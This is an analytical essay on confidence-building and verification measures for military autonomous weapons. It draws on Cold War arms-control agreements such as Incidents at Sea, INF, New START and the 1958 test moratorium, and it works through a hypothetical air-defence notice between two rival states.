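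Three measures deal with autonomous craft that meet a rival's forces: marking them, keeping them out of some areas, and the International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. The agreement's models include the Incidents at Sea Agreement and prize law, the European rules for warships and privateers that operated on their own for long periods. Prize law covered which ships they could attack, how ships identified themselves and how to keep captured crews safe. Horowitz and Scharre want rules that a state would harm itself by breaking. An army that kills soldiers who try to surrender, for example, gives the rest a reason to fight to the end. They also describe how prize law failed in the First World War, when submarines had to surface to follow it and ships could then attack them. A rule that made drones easy to destroy would probably fail in the same way.

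The remaining two concern nuclear forces. People would decide on every launch, and any bomber, submarine or other launch platform designed to return would carry a crew. Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed an uncrewed platform of this kind, and thought it would be easier to give up a weapon nobody had yet than one already in service. But Russian officers had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber.

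The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has tested which measures governments might accept. In May 2024, for the second of her two studies, Puscas asked delegates from all the UN's regional groups to score ten suggestions, several of them in two versions, from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for likely impact. A public commitment to write a national AI strategy was the most acceptable, at 3.7, and scored 3.3 for impact. Agreeing on unacceptable risks and principles for particular uses of AI scored highest for impact, at 3.6, but only 3.2 for acceptability. A new UN expert group scored lowest on both measures, with 2.5 for acceptability and 2.7 for impact. Puscas calls the results illustrative because a larger group might have voted differently.

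Delegates seem to have been more willing to talk than to publish. Regular talks between militaries about scenarios that could escalate scored 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for impact, while publishing information on how a state reviews the legality of its weapons scored 3.0 and 3.3. The UNIDIR list is also broader and less military than Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS list. It includes training for poorer states and efforts to keep AI out of the wrong hands, but it doesn't propose marking drones or giving notice of exercises. That may suit a forum of many states, most of which will never face a rival's drones at sea, but the CNAS list is a more useful starting point for two navies in a strait.

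Chinese writers have also made proposals. CNAS reports that in February 2020 Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the People's Liberation Army argued for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, and that he also used the Incidents at Sea Agreement as his example. Xiao Qian is more cautious in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), a reply to Sisson that Tsinghua University also published separately. She sees a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other less secure, and considers rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". She proposes that both governments identify subjects too sensitive for cooperation, stop adding to them, work together on safety principles and best practices, and keep official channels open in a crisis.

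On the ladder, that would probably allow rivals to share doctrine and testing principles, but not inventories or software. Xiao and Kahl seem to disagree about whether trust has to come first. Xiao wants trust so that cooperation can follow, whereas Kahl looks for steps that neither side would regret even if trust never developed.

Xiao and Sun both call for "red lines", but Xiao means subjects that the two governments won't discuss, while Sun means military uses of AI that both would give up. The governments could hardly agree to give up those uses without discussing them.

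### A notice for one air-defence sector

None of these proposals includes a sample message. Suppose East keeps automated air defences around a port on the strait and wants to warn West about them. The middle column below shows a notice it could send.

| Field | What East sends | What East leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Airspace within 40 km of the port, below 3,000 m | Positions of radars and launchers, and directions in which hills block the radar |
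| Dates | 4 to 18 May, all hours | Times of crew changes and maintenance |
| Mode | Automatic fire at missiles and uncrewed aircraft may be in use at any time | The hours when it is actually in use |
| Human authority | An officer must approve any shot at a crewed aircraft or ship | The officer's rank and location, the time allowed, and what happens if the link fails |
| Contact | Sector duty officer, on an agreed line, day and night, with a code to confirm identity | Internal networks and command arrangements |

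East can safely disclose the area and the contact if the area it names is larger than the ground its radars cover. It can give the dates in whole days. The code protects against a caller who fakes the duty officer's voice, and Kahl suggests agreed ways to verify text and voice messages for this reason.

East can safely disclose its automated mode only in loose terms. Saying that the mode "may be in use at any time" keeps West's drones away without revealing when it is off, while a timetable would show West when to attack. East therefore has good reason to announce that it is switching automation on but much less reason to announce that it is switching it off, even though a pause protocol would depend on East announcing the switch-off.

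The field for human authority needs similar care. A missile that flies at 600 metres a second and appears on radar 30 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. If East had written that an officer may take a minute to approve a shot in manual mode, West would know how fast a missile it needed. Even without a stated time, West learns that its crewed aircraft would face a slower response than its drones.

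A notice like this could also reassure West too much, because East could truthfully promise human approval for shots at crewed aircraft and still kill a pilot without it. In 2003, a Patriot system shot down a British Tornado jet that it had classified as a missile. East's rule would not have required an officer to approve that shot, because the system had not identified its target as a crewed aircraft.

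In 2013, a UN expert group on outer space proposed a test, which Puscas includes in her study, that asks who carries out any such measure, when and how, and who can confirm that they did. West could confirm that someone answers the contact line and watch whether East's defences fire outside the declared area or dates. It could not confirm the mode or the rule on human approval without flying something into the area to see what happened.

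The notice would still help after an incident. If West lost a drone inside the area on 10 May, it could reasonably assume that the defences had acted as East had warned they might. If it lost one 80 kilometres outside it, West would know that something unusual had happened and whom to call.

### What governments already publish

The United States has published some specific rules for its automated weapons. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 lets the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon (its term for one with a human in the loop) select "specific target groups" as well as single targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks would be such a group. Just Security discusses a case in which the tanks scatter before a drone swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one, so even a rival who had read the directive closely could not predict what the swarm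 would do.

According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the American military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The Pentagon has never directly said that it isn't deploying one.

The text may not last either. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the June memorandum ordering an update of the directive also rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security and its attached guidance. A foreign planner has to allow for a published American policy ending when the president who issued it leaves office, or sooner.

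The United States also leads the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. Dozens of states have endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding. They pledge to test their systems throughout their service lives, to be able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways, and to release appropriate information about how they are carrying it out. China and Russia had not endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, so it mostly records what the United States and its partners have told each other.

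In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China calls a weapon unacceptable if it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to do things people did not expect. A weapon apparently needs all five features, so any gun with an override would fall outside the definition. Under the paper, acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. A pause would need that ability, but a rival cannot tell from the paper which Chinese weapons have it.

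All these documents are near the bottom of the ladder. They describe policies for whole armed forces and omit any particular unit's current settings.

### Can an unchecked declaration inform a rival?

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. A costly signal is an act that is easier for an honest sender than for a dishonest one. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can spend something now, for example by moving troops, or it can make a public commitment that would hurt it to break later.

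Suppose West thinks there is a 50% chance that East's drones will hold their fire until someone attacks them. East announces that they will. East would say this whether it was restrained or planning a surprise attack, since it loses nothing by saying so. West should therefore still put the chance at 50%.

East then pulls its drone screen back 20 kilometres, in full view of West's patrols. Suppose a restrained East would do this nine times out of ten, but an East planning an attack would do it only one time in ten, because pulling back would lose it its head start. The chance that East is restrained rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 90%. These numbers are invented. With the same 50% starting chance, the result depends only on how many times likelier a restrained East is to pull back than an East planning an attack.

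A statement with nothing to back it up can still inform when the sender gains nothing by lying. CNAS compares a unilateral declaration about drones to a driver who announces that he will keep to the right and suggests that others do the same. He wants to be believed because he doesn't want a crash either. East's notice that automatic fire may be in use near its port is believable for a similar reason, since East wants West to stay away. A notice that the automatic mode is off is much less believable, because if East were about to attack, it would want West to relax.

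Some threats fail because the rival doesn't believe them, even though the sender badly wants it to. CNAS gives the example of a government that claims to have built a system that would start a war automatically and that its leader cannot stop. The rival would suspect that the leader had kept a way to stop it.

Governments can make a declaration harder to fake. A navy could fund test ranges and staff as well as praising testing in speeches. It could also send accurate notices for years, so that a false one would destroy the record it had built.

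Voluntary reports don't automatically build such a record. States that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention exchange yearly forms about their laboratories, but Puscas found that they do so inconsistently, mainly because they are unwilling. Some forms contain mistakes caused by haste or poor coordination between agencies. A rival may take a mistake for a lie, so a careless report can do more harm than no report.

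### The case for keeping a rival guessing

Some governments may also prefer silence because uncertainty can deter a rival. If West doesn't know which of East's drones will fire, or how quickly, it has to plan for the worst and may decide to leave them alone. Precise disclosure would show West how far it could push, inviting patrols right up to a declared boundary and provocations that stop just short of breaking a declared rule. Ambiguity can also make a small force look more capable than it is.

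*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* quotes the strategists Freedman and Michaels, who say that governments discuss the risk of nuclear war in a crisis but otherwise tend to avoid saying when they might use nuclear weapons. American diplomats have defended vagueness about automated weapons too. According to Just Security, they told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

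The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a president who stays vague about nuclear weapons can still decide to hold back when the time comes, whereas an automated defence follows a rule programmed in advance. Vagueness then hides a fixed rule that the rival may break without knowing it exists. West's officers might stay away from East's defences, but they might also send in drones to find out what the systems do, which would cause the encounters East hoped to deter. And if West does plan for the worst, it has a reason to put its own defences in automatic mode.

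Freedman and Michaels also write that deterrence depends on how a threat is "communicated and understood". East cannot deter West from crossing a line unless West knows about it.

Both arguments have some merit, but they apply to different information. UN experts distinguish measures about capabilities from measures about behaviour, and a government could be clear about its behaviour while staying vague about its capabilities. Under Kahl's proposal for routine encounters, both militaries would pledge that a person must authorise any use of weapons when, say, one side's aircraft intercept the other's in peacetime. East could make this pledge without revealing how many drones it has or how fast they would react in a war.

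A promise to wait for a person also gives a rival a clue to reaction time, so the two cannot always be separated. The risk is smaller in peacetime, when a ship can usually tolerate the delay. It grows as a crisis deepens, and East may want to withdraw the promise just when West most needs to rely on it.

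## What did past agreements let adversaries see and check?

Washington and Moscow have exchanged warnings and promises about their forces since the 1960s, and some of these arrangements kept working when relations were very bad. Agreements on conduct regulate how forces behave near each other and how the two sides communicate, while agreements on numbers limit weapons and let each side count what the other has. Two states with automated forces could borrow from both kinds, but both rely mostly on what a rival can see or count.

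### Messages between governments

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link for emergencies. It carried typed messages, not speech, over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side promised to deliver the other's messages to its leader promptly.

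The hotline let a government explain a movement that the other side could already see. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that aircraft from an American carrier were flying to the ship to investigate. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. They had only Johnson's word for the purpose of the flight, but they could watch where the aircraft went.

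The Accident Measures Agreement of September 1971 requires each side to report immediately any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war, and to try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. Each side must also report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk.

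Neither side could check whether the other was reporting everything. The Soviet government does not appear to have told Washington about the false alarm that Petrov handled in 1983, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. A government has good reasons to keep quiet about its own dangerous malfunctions, and its rival may never find out about them.

Missile launches are much harder to hide. The 1971 agreement required notice of launches that would leave a country's territory in the direction of the other side. A 1988 agreement extended this to every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine, wherever it was heading. Each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. Early-warning satellites would detect the launch anyway, so a missing notice would soon be obvious. China and Russia also notify each other of launches (Kühn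 and Williams, 2024, *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*).

### Rules for ships and aircraft that meet

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with forces at much closer range. By the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships were bumping each other and aircraft were making threatening passes over them. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. The two navies needed only two sessions of nine days each to reach agreement. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith attributes this to practical discussions between naval staffs who avoided political attention.

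Most of the rules concern acts that a sailor on the other ship can see. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, ships must avoid collisions and stay out of the other side's formations, and they must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges. Aircraft must not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. Spy ships may keep watching, but according to *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016), they must stay far enough away to avoid a collision and must not embarrass or endanger the ships they are following.

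The rule against simulating attacks covers aiming a gun, missile launcher or torpedo tube at the other side. A gun that automatically turned to follow a passing patrol aircraft could therefore break the rule without anyone on board intending it.

Each side also gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. When ships are close together, captains signal what they are about to do. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, explains the code that the two navies adopted in 1974, which captains can use without speaking each other's language. A ship first sends a group of characters that identifies the code, then sends its signals, by flag, flashing light or radio.

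The navies handle incidents themselves. The ship's report goes to naval headquarters, which can raise the matter with the other country's naval attaché, the navy's representative at the embassy. The U.S. Navy instruction states that these exchanges are not diplomatic protests. A detailed report follows within 15 working days, including when the Russians accuse an American ship, and both sides discuss the cases at an annual review.

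Under the instruction, commanders should also send evidence: a chronology, charts and preferably video, with part of their own ship in the foreground to give perspective. A ship's wake is useful because it shows the course the ship has just taken. To prove that a gun was trained on them, they need film or a series of photographs of the weapon moving.

The agreement covers submarines only when they are on the surface and aircraft only when they are manned. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, then struck and destroyed it. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, argues that the fighter's actions would have violated the agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

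### A duty to stop when asked

In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, the top American military officer, suggested a similar forum for confrontations on land and in territorial waters. The two countries' military chiefs signed the resulting agreement in June 1989. Its text, in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), covers four kinds of peacetime activity near the other side's forces: straying into its territory, using lasers dangerously, hampering its forces in an agreed "Special Caution Area", and interfering with its command and control networks.

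The agreement sets out how to stop two of these activities. If American troops think a Soviet laser could injure them, they must immediately try to contact the Soviet unit and ask it to stop. The Soviet unit must then investigate and turn the laser off if it could cause harm. If one side's command networks suffer interference, it may tell the other side, which must quickly stop if it finds that it is causing the interference. The agreement's annex lists the radio frequencies to use, including a channel for communication between ground vehicles.

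This is probably the closest of these agreements to a pause protocol. Both sides know how to send the message that triggers it, and a named activity then stops. But only the side causing the danger has to stop, and it decides for itself whether it is the cause. The agreement sets no minimum time before the activity can resume, and it does not limit the right of self-defence.

It may also protect drones better than the 1972 agreement does. It defines equipment as any ship, aircraft or ground hardware of the armed forces, without requiring a crew, and it defines interference to include actions that hamper the signals controlling equipment. On a plain reading, if one side jammed a nearby drone's control link in peacetime and this could make the drone crash, the other side could ask for the jamming to stop. In the strait example, that would address the danger that jamming pushes East's drones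 to operate autonomously.

Special Caution Areas work more like a standing arrangement. Either side can propose a region, and the other can decline. Once they agree, the commanders there must stay in contact and take any other measures the two sides have agreed on. Either side can end the arrangement by giving timely notice of the date and hour it will end. Two navies could use such an area to test limits on automated fire without changing the rules for their other forces.

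### Did the 1972 agreement make the sea safer?

Incidents between the two navies seem to have become rarer. The naval historian Winkler (2016) reports in *Trust Began with a Lie* that their number fell substantially during the agreement's first decade. John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, credit the agreement with making confrontations fewer and less severe. The number of incidents is an imperfect measure of how dangerous each meeting was, though, because it also depends on how often the ships met. If two navies meet twice as often but have the same number of incidents, each meeting is half as likely to lead to one.

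It is harder to say what caused the fall. The agreement came during détente, the thaw in US-Soviet relations in the early 1970s, and better relations could have led to both the agreement and the better behaviour. Redden and Saunders list détente as one of three main reasons for the agreement, along with fear that an incident would escalate and the fact that both navies were now doing similar surveillance, so both stood to gain from rules. The U.S. Naval Institute traces the idea to the Johnson administration, before the thaw under President Nixon, which suggests that détente helped complete an existing plan.

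In October 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain and law professor, notes that there were no serious incidents (2012). This is encouraging, but it happened during détente, so it does not show whether the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement or the better relations between the two countries prevented them.

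The years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 are a better test of the agreement. In April 1980, the United States sent a landing ship, the *Harlan County*, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), Washington accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days, and two more incidents followed that month. These incidents suggest that the agreement alone had not kept the ships apart.

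American officials considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went, but they declined the lavish social programme outside Moscow. The Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

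The channel produced clearer results in 1983. After Soviet forces shot down the South Korean airliner, Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese efforts to recover the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and Admiral Sylvester Foley, commander of the Pacific Fleet, said the harassment then stopped. The same year, Lehman said other kinds of Soviet harassment had ended after the Americans raised them at annual reviews. He added that the US Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers because the Soviets had complained.

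Most of this testimony comes from American officers who had helped run the agreement and had reason to be proud of it. Still, the agreement explains better than détente why particular practices stopped after 1972. Détente probably explains much of the agreement's timing, but it can't easily explain why the Soviet navy backed down in one of the worst years of the late Cold War. No one knows how many collisions the agreement prevented.

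The rivalry continued. The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang argues that the agreement changed only the form of the two countries' confrontation and did not ease the tension between them. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed. Changing the form of a confrontation would be enough for a pause protocol, though, because two states could remain enemies and still prefer that their machines not start the fighting.

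### Counting missiles

Early agreements limiting the number of weapons relied on what each side could see from a distance. The US-Soviet arms agreements of 1972 were checked by "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a country's own satellites, radars and listening posts. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's systems and not to deliberately conceal weapons in ways that would obstruct checking. This worked for missile silos, which are large, take a long time to build and cannot move, but satellites could not show how many warheads were on the missile inside.

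The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 added inspectors on the ground. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors first confirmed the numbers each side had declared, then watched crews destroy the missiles, a total of 2,692 by 1991. They could also visit declared sites at short notice. A total ban is simpler to check than a limit because any missile found after the deadline is a violation.

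Each side also kept a permanent watch outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The Soviet Union was still allowed to build the long-range SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors at Votkinsk therefore measured the containers leaving the factory and X-rayed some of them.

The INF inspections ended in 2001, as planned. Years later, the United States accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond 500 kilometres. Russia said the missile's range was shorter, and in January 2019 it showed the missile's container and launcher to foreign officers and journalists. The United States replied that a parked launcher couldn't show how far the missile would fly, and it left the treaty that August. A gun's software mode is even harder to check, because a long test flight can reveal a missile's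 range, but a gun can stay in automatic mode for months without doing anything unusual.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had the most detailed checks of any agreement then in force between them. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Twice a year they exchanged figures on their forces and their locations. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own number, and each side notified the other when one moved to another base, left service or underwent certain other changes. They also exchanged telemetry, the technical data missiles transmit in flight, from up to five test launches a year.

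Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage sites. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it enough for them to count its warheads and compare the total with the declared number. Covers over the warheads hid their design.

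A few inspections can reveal a false declaration if inspectors choose what to check at random. Suppose 5 of the 50 missiles at a base carry more warheads than declared. One random check has a 10% chance of finding one of them. If the owner leaves the extra warheads in place, ten separate checks have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one. The method depends on the missiles staying as they are. Once the inspectors named a base, the hosts could not move missiles out, and removing warheads takes time and equipment. Random checks are less suited to verifying a gun's mode, which a crew could change before the inspectors reached it.

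By early 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START. The inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from travelling. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. Both governments said they would stay within its limits, but Russia stopped providing data, and the United States then withheld its own.

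The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen that November. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that they pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks but reached no concrete agreement. American and Russian satellites can still count silos and submarines, but without inspections each country has to estimate how many warheads the other has loaded.

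### Watching exercises and movements

European states, the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada adopted the Vienna Document in 1990 to make troop movements less alarming. Under the latest version, from 2011, members exchange information about their forces every year. They give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops and invite observers to those with at least 13,000. Separate thresholds apply to tanks and artillery. A member that sees unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours.

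Thresholds like these give a government a reason to report a number just below them. Russia and Belarus said 12,700 troops would take part in their 2017 Zapad exercise, but several Western governments believed the real number was far higher. A state can also avoid giving advance notice by calling a surprise drill, because exercises that the troops themselves don't know about beforehand are exempt. A rule for automated forces would have similar loopholes if it required notice only when, say, 20 drones switched to autonomous operation at once.

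In February 2022 Ukraine asked Russia to explain the troops massing near Ukraine's border. Russia gave no adequate explanation within the 48 hours allowed, stayed away from the meeting that followed, and invaded less than two weeks after the request. The procedure could not stop a government that had decided to attack, but it gave Ukraine a formal way to show other states that Russia would not explain a buildup they could all see in satellite photographs.

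The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to take pictures. The visiting country gave 72 hours' notice, and officers from the host country flew on the aircraft. The pictures could show details about 30 centimetres across, enough to recognise many military vehicles. Every member could obtain the pictures, which helped countries without spy satellites. The United States left in November 2020, complaining among other things that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, and Russia left in December 2021.

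An Open Skies photograph of an air-defence battery could show how many launchers it had and whether they had moved since the last flight, but not which mode the battery was in.

### Which of these features does software lack?

Five features recur in the agreements that worked, at least for a time. The table compares these features with those of a promise to keep a weapon in manual mode.

| Feature | Example from the record | A promise about a software mode |
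|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Numbered missiles under New START | Missing: an update can change every weapon at once |
| Observable behaviour | A gun aimed at another ship | Mostly missing until the weapon moves or fires |
| Professional contact | The annual naval reviews | Possible, if the officers understand the software |
| Reciprocity | Each navy changed practices the other disliked | Possible, but a hidden breach brings no response |
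| Survival in bad times | The review in Moscow in 1980 | Untested |

According to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a rival can usually check a drone's movements, markings and broadcasts, and sometimes whether it carries weapons. It can't readily check whether the drone is flying itself or has a remote pilot, or how it will respond to an attack. Rivals probably couldn't verify the number of drones in an area either, because many are small and hard to detect. The report recommends basing agreements on what rivals can check, since unverifiable promises would create suspicion even when both sides kept them.

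In 1994, Russia and the United States pledged not to keep long-range nuclear missiles aimed at each other. Missile targets are also set in software, so neither side could confirm that the other had kept its promise.

Professional contact doesn't require seeing a setting, and the naval reviews show that it can achieve a lot. Before the first review, in May 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told his American team to be completely honest and not to take an interest in Soviet secrets. When the Soviet delegation's luggage went missing on the way, Weinel joked to their admiral that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. The admiral told people for the rest of the visit how honest Weinel was. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, an American diplomat at two reviews in the mid-1980s heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish the pilot.

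Such an admission would be harder to make about software. The Soviet admiral knew what the pilot had done and could punish him, but if an automated battery fired at a drone, an officer might be unable to explain why it fired and have no one to punish. The reviews were also private, whereas today footage of an incident can be online before the two navies have spoken.

Reciprocity also depends on each side seeing what the other does. Under the 1972 agreement, a Soviet captain who aimed his guns at an American ship could expect the Americans to film it, complain and perhaps do the same to a Soviet ship. If East secretly left its air defences in automatic mode during a pause, West would not know it had reason to respond. Even if East complied, West might wrongly suspect it of cheating and return its own defences to automatic mode.

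The conduct agreements have survived crises better than the agreements on numbers, probably because they require less of governments. The 1972 agreement did not require either side to let foreign inspectors into its missile bases, and both navies had reason to avoid accidental collisions. Captain Edward Melanson, a member of the American delegation, thought the Soviet navy also wanted to protect the agreement because it valued a bilateral relationship with the US Navy that set it apart from the other Soviet services. Other navies copied the model, including Britain's. The British-Soviet agreement of July 1986 appears in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement concerning the Prevention of Incidents at Sea beyond the Territorial Sea* (1987).

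Agreements that survive do not always prevent violence. CNAS says Indian and Chinese troops fought a series of deadly clashes on their disputed border from 2020, despite several agreements meant to keep it calm. The agreements may still have saved lives, because they had limited weapons along the border and the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. But cooperation has since broken down, and CNAS warns that breaking one rule can make both sides less willing to keep the rest. In a crisis, a government can use the other side's violation to justify escalating.

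### Regulating behaviour instead of hardware

Ulrich Kühn of the University of Hamburg and Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies consider classical nuclear arms control dead and want to build on the tradition of agreements on conduct. The old agreements involved two rivals, but the United States now has to consider both Russia and China. Software is harder to regulate than missiles, and partisan division in Congress has made it difficult for an American president to conclude a treaty and keep it.

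Kühn and Williams propose an alternative, "behavioral arms control", which uses informal steps to restrict actions likely to cause escalation without limiting capabilities. Governments could make joint declarations, or announce their own restraint and invite others to match it, as the American and Soviet presidents did when they cut short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. They suggest discouraging cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and attacks on early-warning satellites. They also want the United States and China to prevent a norm of handing certain nuclear command decisions to AI without human oversight.

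They think this approach could suit China, which has refused to start with verifiable limits on its nuclear forces but already belongs to more than a dozen multilateral arms-control and disarmament arrangements. Informal steps could begin where both governments already want to avoid an accident, and perhaps lead to formal limits later.

Kühn and Williams raise several objections themselves. Somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as "responsible", and a powerful country may choose a definition that suits its own forces. American allies in Asia might worry that China would use the talks to divide them from Washington. China might also not be interested. Its diplomats have said that preventing crises should come before managing them, which Kühn and Williams take to mean that the United States should stop sending warships through waters near China.

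Better signals would also have little effect on a government that was using danger to push its rival out. Redden and Saunders argue that Chinese crews harassed American surveillance ships and aircraft to make their missions riskier, even though rules against dangerous manoeuvres already existed. The 1972 agreement, by contrast, suited two navies that both wanted to stop risking collisions.

The proposal on nuclear command also stretches the meaning of behaviour to include a government's decision about how much authority to give a computer. Outsiders cannot observe that decision in the way that a satellite can detect an attack on another satellite. A behavioural agreement covering it would rest on an unchecked promise, as a pledge about a gun's mode does.

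The approach would still allow some useful rules for the forces in the strait. East and West could agree that armed drones will stay at least five kilometres from crewed ships, that neither side will jam a drone's control link in peacetime, and that a drone will turn away after a set radio warning. West could check the distance every day with its own radar and would quickly learn whether the drones responded to the warning. After a quiet year, West would know a good deal about how East's drones behave on patrol but almost nothing about what they would do under fire.

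## Have adversaries stood forces down by agreement before?

The agreements on conduct left each side's weapons ready to fire. A pause would require more, because both sides would have to stop using something they had. The United States and its nuclear rivals have done this, or promised to, at least three times. They stopped test explosions in 1958, took bombers and some missiles off alert in 1991, and later in the 1990s promised not to keep missiles aimed at each other. Washington and Moscow also planned a joint early-warning centre, which might have kept a false alarm from ending such an arrangement.

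### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 October 1958, as talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons. According to Time's *The Atom*, they promised to hold off for a year if, among other conditions, their monitoring system detected no Soviet explosions. The Americans had hurried through a series of small tests in Nevada just before the deadline. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped.

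Each side could detect the other's large nuclear tests without inspectors, because instruments can pick up a big explosion from thousands of kilometres away. Small underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes.

In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their pause in nuclear testing to the end of the year, and Time reported that the Soviet Union would not test again until another country did. The pause continued after December with no fixed end date. France, which had made no promise to pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union could have treated the French test as grounds to resume its own, but it waited another year and a half.

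On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of about 50 nuclear tests. Khrushchev blamed Western threats of war over Germany and said his government had acted "with an aching heart", according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. The Kennedy administration replied that Moscow had abandoned serious negotiations so that it would be free to test, according to a statement kept by the American Presidency Project. Two weeks later the United States carried out a small underground test in Nevada.

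Both countries could end the pause at once, but only the Soviet Union was ready to make good use of ending it. The Soviet series had taken much longer than two weeks to prepare. At an American meeting recorded in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an official named Scoville estimated that Soviet planners had been arranging the logistics since the spring and had begun the main build-up in the north in about July. Soviet designers had been working hard on new weapons since 1958. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the same meeting that testing effectively and quickly enough underground would be hard.

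Kennedy drew this lesson. Another report in Time's *The Atom* describes him asking for inspections to catch preparations for a test, as well as monitors to detect the test itself. Monitors could also miss preparations during a pause in automated fire. West's radar would probably detect the first drone that fired by itself, but it would not show East's engineers using the pause to improve their software.

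### The reciprocal steps of 1991

The steps of 1991 followed a failed coup in Moscow that August, which left it unclear for three days who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. On 27 September President Bush announced nuclear cuts that he would make without waiting for a treaty. The next day his defence secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered the crews of 280 bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles to stand down from alerts they had kept for more than 30 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts* (1991). Cheney challenged the Soviet leaders to respond in kind.

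*Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) describes how the United States stood nuclear forces down. The Air Force unloaded the bombers and put their weapons into storage. In the missile silos, crews pinned open the safety switches so that the engines could not ignite. The president also took the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines off alert. This took only a few days. To undo it, the Air Force would have had to reload the bombers and send people into each silo to remove the pins.

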